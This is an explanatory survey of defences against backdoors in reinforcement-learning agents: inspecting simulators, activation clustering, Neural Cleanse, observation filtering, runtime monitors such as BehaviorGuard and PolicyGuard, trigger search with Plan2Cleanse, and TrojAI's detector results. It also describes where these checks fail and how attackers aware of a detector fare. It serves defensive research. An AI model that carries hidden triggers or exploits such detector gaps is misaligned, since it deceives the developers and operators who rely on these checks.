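When the simulator may be malicious, Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, so that developers can inspect the code. Developers can then find the cause directly, without any clean training data. For example, they could discover that the program sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one.

Rathbun and colleagues warn that inspection is "not infallible", because legitimate simulators also alter images and actions at random. This practice, called domain randomisation, helps a policy cope with differences between the simulation and the real world. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a random change serves this purpose or depends on a trigger and a particular action. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that future detectors could look for the same connection in the training data, but they expect that it will be difficult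 to avoid many false alarms.

Inspection also helps only if the inspected code is the code that runs. A developer may read clean source code and then install a prebuilt program compiled from a different version. Compiling the inspected code in-house avoids this, though the simulator may still depend on outside libraries that nobody has checked. A client who trains an agent on a cloud provider's simulator may have no way to confirm which code ran, and then has little to examine except the finished policy.

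## Testing a trained policy for hidden triggers

A client who cannot check the simulator, or who downloads an agent someone else trained, still has the finished policy. Testers can examine its network, filter its observations, monitor its behavior after deployment, or search for the trigger. Each approach has found or blocked backdoors in experiments, but each needs something the client may not have, such as clean data or a simulator that has not been tampered with.

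### Methods borrowed from image classification

When Kiourti and colleagues planted their backdoors in 2019, the existing defences were all designed for image classifiers. They tried two of these defences on their poisoned Breakout agents.

Activation clustering needs the training data. The tester takes the training images for which the network chose a particular action, records the network's last-layer activity for each, and sorts these records into two groups. In a backdoored classifier, the poisoned images tend to form their own group, because the network bases their label on the trigger instead of the features it uses for clean images.

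This failed on the Breakout agent, partly because too few of its training images contained the trigger to form a group. The agent also seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons on clean images, so the clean images alone split into two groups. Even when 10% of the sample was poisoned, the poisoned images fell inside one of the clean groups. Sorting into three groups separated the poisoned images, but the researchers could tell only because they already knew which images they had poisoned.

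A related method removes unusual training examples and then retrains the network. Kiourti and colleagues point out that this is hard to do with an agent. Retraining it in the environment could bring in new poisoned observations, and there are no correct answers to train it on instead.

For each action, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the network choose that action whatever else is in the image. It needs no training data. On an agent whose backdoor targeted a single action, it recovered a patch so close to the real trigger that a tester could recognise it by eye.

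The method failed on an agent that had learned to act at random when it saw the trigger. The four searches, one for each action in the game, returned four different patches, and none was the real trigger. The method assumes that a trigger leads to one particular output, but this agent's trigger led to all four actions, so it was a poor match for any of the searches.

### Filtering observations with clean data

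In 2022, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed state sanitisation, a defence that changes the policy's observations but not the policy itself. As *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes it, the tester collects observations from runs without the trigger and calculates the main directions in which they vary. These directions define a "safe subspace" $E$, and a filter projects each new observation onto $E$ before the policy receives it.

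Let $P$ be the projection, $s$ an ordinary observation in $E$, and $f$ the change that the trigger makes. If $f$ is at right angles to every direction in $E$, then

$$P(s+f)=Ps+Pf=s+0=s.$$

The policy receives the ordinary observation and acts as if the trigger were absent. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or look inside the network.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the method to controllers for mobile phone networks and gives a statistical guarantee that, with enough clean data, the filtered policy is very likely to perform close to normal. The guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and triggered observations stay below a fixed size on average. The policy must also match a good policy on ordinary observations, and its output must not change too abruptly as the observation changes. A tester who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it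 lies outside the safe subspace.

The amount of clean data needed depends on the task. A sample of $n$ observations can reveal at most $n$ directions. In the 2024 paper's Breakout test, the safe subspace had 20,000 dimensions, so the tester needed at least 20,000 clean observations. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses 2,048 by default and reports full recovery with eight, which suggests that its controller's ordinary observations vary in very few directions. In both cases, the data must come from an environment the tester knows is free of the trigger.

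Two papers disagree about how much the filter harms ordinary performance. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) found that it cut the trigger-free score from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin et al., 2026) measured a fall of about 6% in Breakout, from 22.9 to 21.5. The amount of clean data probably does not explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues used 12,000 steps and Yu and colleagues used ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps each.

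The length of the games may explain part of it. Chen and colleagues stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps, which left less time for small errors to build up. Their figures for the filter are also identical with and without the trigger, down to the standard deviations. A perfect filter could produce this, but their figures for a defence that works by retraining are also identical with and without the trigger, so the paper may list one set of results twice.

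### Watching the policy at work

BehaviorGuard runs alongside the policy and monitors the probability the policy gives to each action. The developer first records clean runs and calculates the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At each later step $t$, the program compares the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$ with these averages:

$$D_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

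The published formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma_k$ to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the delivery robot usually gives going forward a probability of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each of its other three actions a probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its score on clean runs then averages about 2. If it sees a trigger and gives turning right a probability of 0.97 and each other action 0.01, the score rises to about 178.

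The score does not depend on the robot's location, so a correct right turn at a rarely visited junction could also score highly. BehaviorGuard therefore steps in only if the score stays high for several steps in a row. It then replaces the policy's action, half of the time, with the action that was most common at the same step number in the clean runs, regardless of where the robot was in the building.

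Yu and colleagues tested the defence on four Atari games, three two-player contests between simulated robots, and two teams of cooperating agents. The table gives average Atari scores over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger | BehaviorGuard, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 465 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 775 |
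| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | 1,673 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

In the two-player contests, the trigger cut the victims' win rates from 33–50% to 16–19%, and the defence restored them to 37–50%. The cooperating teams recovered from 22% to 97% and from 36% to 94%. Without the trigger, the defence lowered performance by at most 0.6 percentage points in any of the nine tasks.

BehaviorGuard also worked against the kind of backdoor that Neural Cleanse had missed. When the trigger caused varied actions in Breakout, the defence raised the score from 213 to 495. Against an attack that kept its false rewards within the normal range, it recovered all of the lost performance. SHINE and BIRD, two methods that reconstruct the trigger and retrain the policy, recovered 72% and 64% respectively.

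Some of these scores are surprisingly high. Blocking a backdoor should return the agent to its normal score, but the Breakout agent scored 73 points above it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the defence may have a regularising effect, but they do not test this. It is also unclear why actions chosen by step number would help so much in a game where the ball can be anywhere. The replacement actions may work less well for a robot whose surroundings change between episodes.

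BehaviorGuard can also score a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps that have unusual scores. It raises an alarm when the run's score exceeds a threshold that 95% of clean runs stay below, so about one clean run in twenty should cause a false alarm. Yu and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored case than to a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and BehaviorGuard scored above 0.90 in all four Atari games.

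Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts a policy's action probabilities, even when the trigger is absent. Their results support this for the attacks tested, but it can't be true of every backdoor, because a backdoored policy can match a clean one on every ordinary observation. Detecting such a shift also requires trigger-free runs from a clean policy, because a baseline taken from the suspect policy's own runs would already include the shift. They suggest using existing logs or a limited number of new runs, but a client who has downloaded one suspect agent may have no records from a clean one.

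The defence is quick to run. Calibration took 19 minutes, and 1,000 episodes then took 16 minutes instead of 14. State sanitisation took 77 minutes for the same number of episodes. SHINE took almost seven hours in total, mostly to reconstruct the trigger. SHINE was one of the best defences in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, even after exchanging emails with its first author.

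*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) also monitors a policy while it runs, but needs only its observations and actions, not its action probabilities. It trains a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, on 20,000 clean episodes. The model gives a variance with each prediction, which is larger for situations unlike those it has seen, and PolicyGuard treats a high variance as a sign of a backdoor. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher variance on average, but any particular triggered step may not stand out.

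PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four two-player contests. Against Q-Incept in Pong, it flagged 75% of triggered steps and 10% of ordinary ones. If the trigger appeared in 1% of steps, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct one. An operator could not stop a robot at every alarm, and likewise a reviewer could not rely on the language-model auditor whose alarms were right only 4.5% of the time.

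In two of the contests, Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector. The backdoor either failed to form or came with much worse ordinary performance and higher variance than normal. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested BehaviorGuard against attackers who try to keep the drift small.

### Searching for the trigger by planning ahead

Plan2Cleanse tries to set off the backdoor in a simulator before the agent goes to work. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. The search simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends more of its effort on those that have turned out well so far. Here, a sequence turns out well if the suspect agent does badly:

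$$\text{score}(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right]$$

An opponent or another device on the network takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward. The tester replays the best candidates and accepts one as a trigger only if it reliably causes a failure, such as a fall or a lost connection. The tester must define failure in advance.

Chen and colleagues tried this on two simulated two-player robot races, one between four-legged "ants" and one between humanoids, and on a simulated mobile phone network. They compared it with random search and with *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier defence for competitive games that trains a second agent to look for the trigger. Each search could use up to 1,000 episodes. The table shows how often a search found at least one trigger.

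| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents, so a positive result was reliable in these tests. Plan2Cleanse had its biggest advantage on backdoors that respond only rarely. The Ant race is a weak test because random search did about as well on it as PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse can also do better with more episodes, and its paper reports 80% on the Humanoid race with 3,000.

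Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can protect the agent without retraining. When the opponent does something close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. In the Humanoid race, this raised the agent's win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra planning. In the Ant race, PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent, did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

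Each replacement action in the two races required about 2,000 simulated steps. In the network task, which was much simpler, a replacement took 26 milliseconds on average. The developer therefore needs a fast, reasonably accurate simulator both during testing and while the agent is in use.

For Atari games, Plan2Cleanse instead covers one part of the image at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. If covering the same region keeps changing the action, that region probably contains the trigger. Only 15 to 64 of every 1,000 images gave a clear result. Of those, between 70% and 94% pointed to the right region, depending on the trigger.

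With this protection, the average Pong score under the trigger rose from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In Breakout it rose from 16.3 to 20.5, which recovers about 64% of the loss. Trigger-free scores did not change because the program never intervened. Neural Cleanse did much worse as a repair, leaving the Breakout agent with a score of 6.5 under the trigger and cutting its trigger-free score from 22.9 to 8.2.

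The Atari method can locate a trigger only in images that already contain it. It could help an operator whose agent is under attack, but a developer testing the agent before use would have no such images.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest independent comparison of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Competing teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three reinforcement learning tasks. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava. In Colorful Memory, it has to remember an object and find the matching one. In Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives to a target and avoids an obstacle.

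| Task | Agents tested | Detectors included | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These scores are high, but the averages include only detectors that passed a minimum standard. Teams could also submit many versions and adjust them as the scores came in. All the agents had learned fairly simple tasks, and none used camera images.

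Detectors were less accurate on agents that performed well, as successful backdoored agents do. In Safety Gymnasium, they correctly classified the 43 agents with a success rate below 98.5% in one of the test environments 93.9% of the time, but the 37 agents above that rate only 84.5% of the time. The report gives margins of error of about three and four percentage points for these figures, but they are probably too narrow because the calculation treats eight detectors' verdicts on the same agent as independent.

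Weight analysis, one of the programme's two main approaches, looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running it. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small networks and when the tester has a set of models for comparison. The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs more computation, but its performance held up better on larger models.

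Neither approach carried over easily from one type of AI to another. In a 2024 round on large language models, the submitted detectors had an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing. The good results on small agents therefore don't justify trusting such detectors on language-model agents.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | Clean data | Trusted simulator | Access to the network | Repeated trials |
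|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | No, but needs the original training data | No | Internal activity | No |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | Weights | One search for each action |
| State sanitisation | Trigger-free observations | Only if the clean data come from one | No | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Clean runs | Only if there are no clean logs | Action probabilities | No |
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 clean episodes in the tests | Or another clean environment | No | No |
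| PolicyCleanse | No | Yes | Only to retrain the policy | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | Yes | No | Up to 1,000 episodes per search |
| Weight analysis | No, but works best with reference models | No | Weights | No |

A developer whose only simulator is malicious has no source of clean data and nowhere to run a reliable search for triggers. Weight analysis avoids both problems, but it requires a collection of similar agents, some clean and some backdoored. TrojAI built such collections for its competition, but a robot company with one suspect policy would have to train its own.

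### Why a negative result does not certify a policy

A backdoored policy can match a clean one on every observation the tester tries, so even a million correct responses cannot rule out a backdoor. A better search is more likely to include the trigger, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can still miss rare triggers.

A negative result is still useful evidence, and its strength depends on how often the test finds a backdoor that is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a policy has a backdoor, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test finds a proportion $d$ of backdoors, the chance that a policy has one after a negative result is

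$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}.$$

The chance falls to about 0.03% with Plan2Cleanse's rate of 99.7% on the Humanoid race. It falls to 2.9% with Plan2Cleanse's rate of 73.5% on the least responsive network backdoors, and only to 8.9% with PolicyCleanse's rate of 12.1% on the same backdoors.

Someone testing a real policy does not know which of these rates applies, because researchers measured them on backdoors they had planted themselves, and an attacker's backdoor may be quite different. Later studies, including *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* and one by Guo and Huang, report that some general-purpose defences fail against certain backdoors.

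Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search with different random seeds. If each search independently missed 26.5% of backdoors, five searches would all miss a given backdoor only about 0.1% of the time. But every repetition will miss a trigger that lies outside the inputs the search can try.

A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training often leaves "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a particular input can exploit even though nobody planted them. A trigger found by a search may therefore reflect poor training rather than an attack, though the developer would want to fix it either way.

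After repairing the policy, the developer still can't be sure it is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, and they warn that weaknesses may remain after a repair. The developer can test the repaired policy again, but another negative result would have the same limits as the first.
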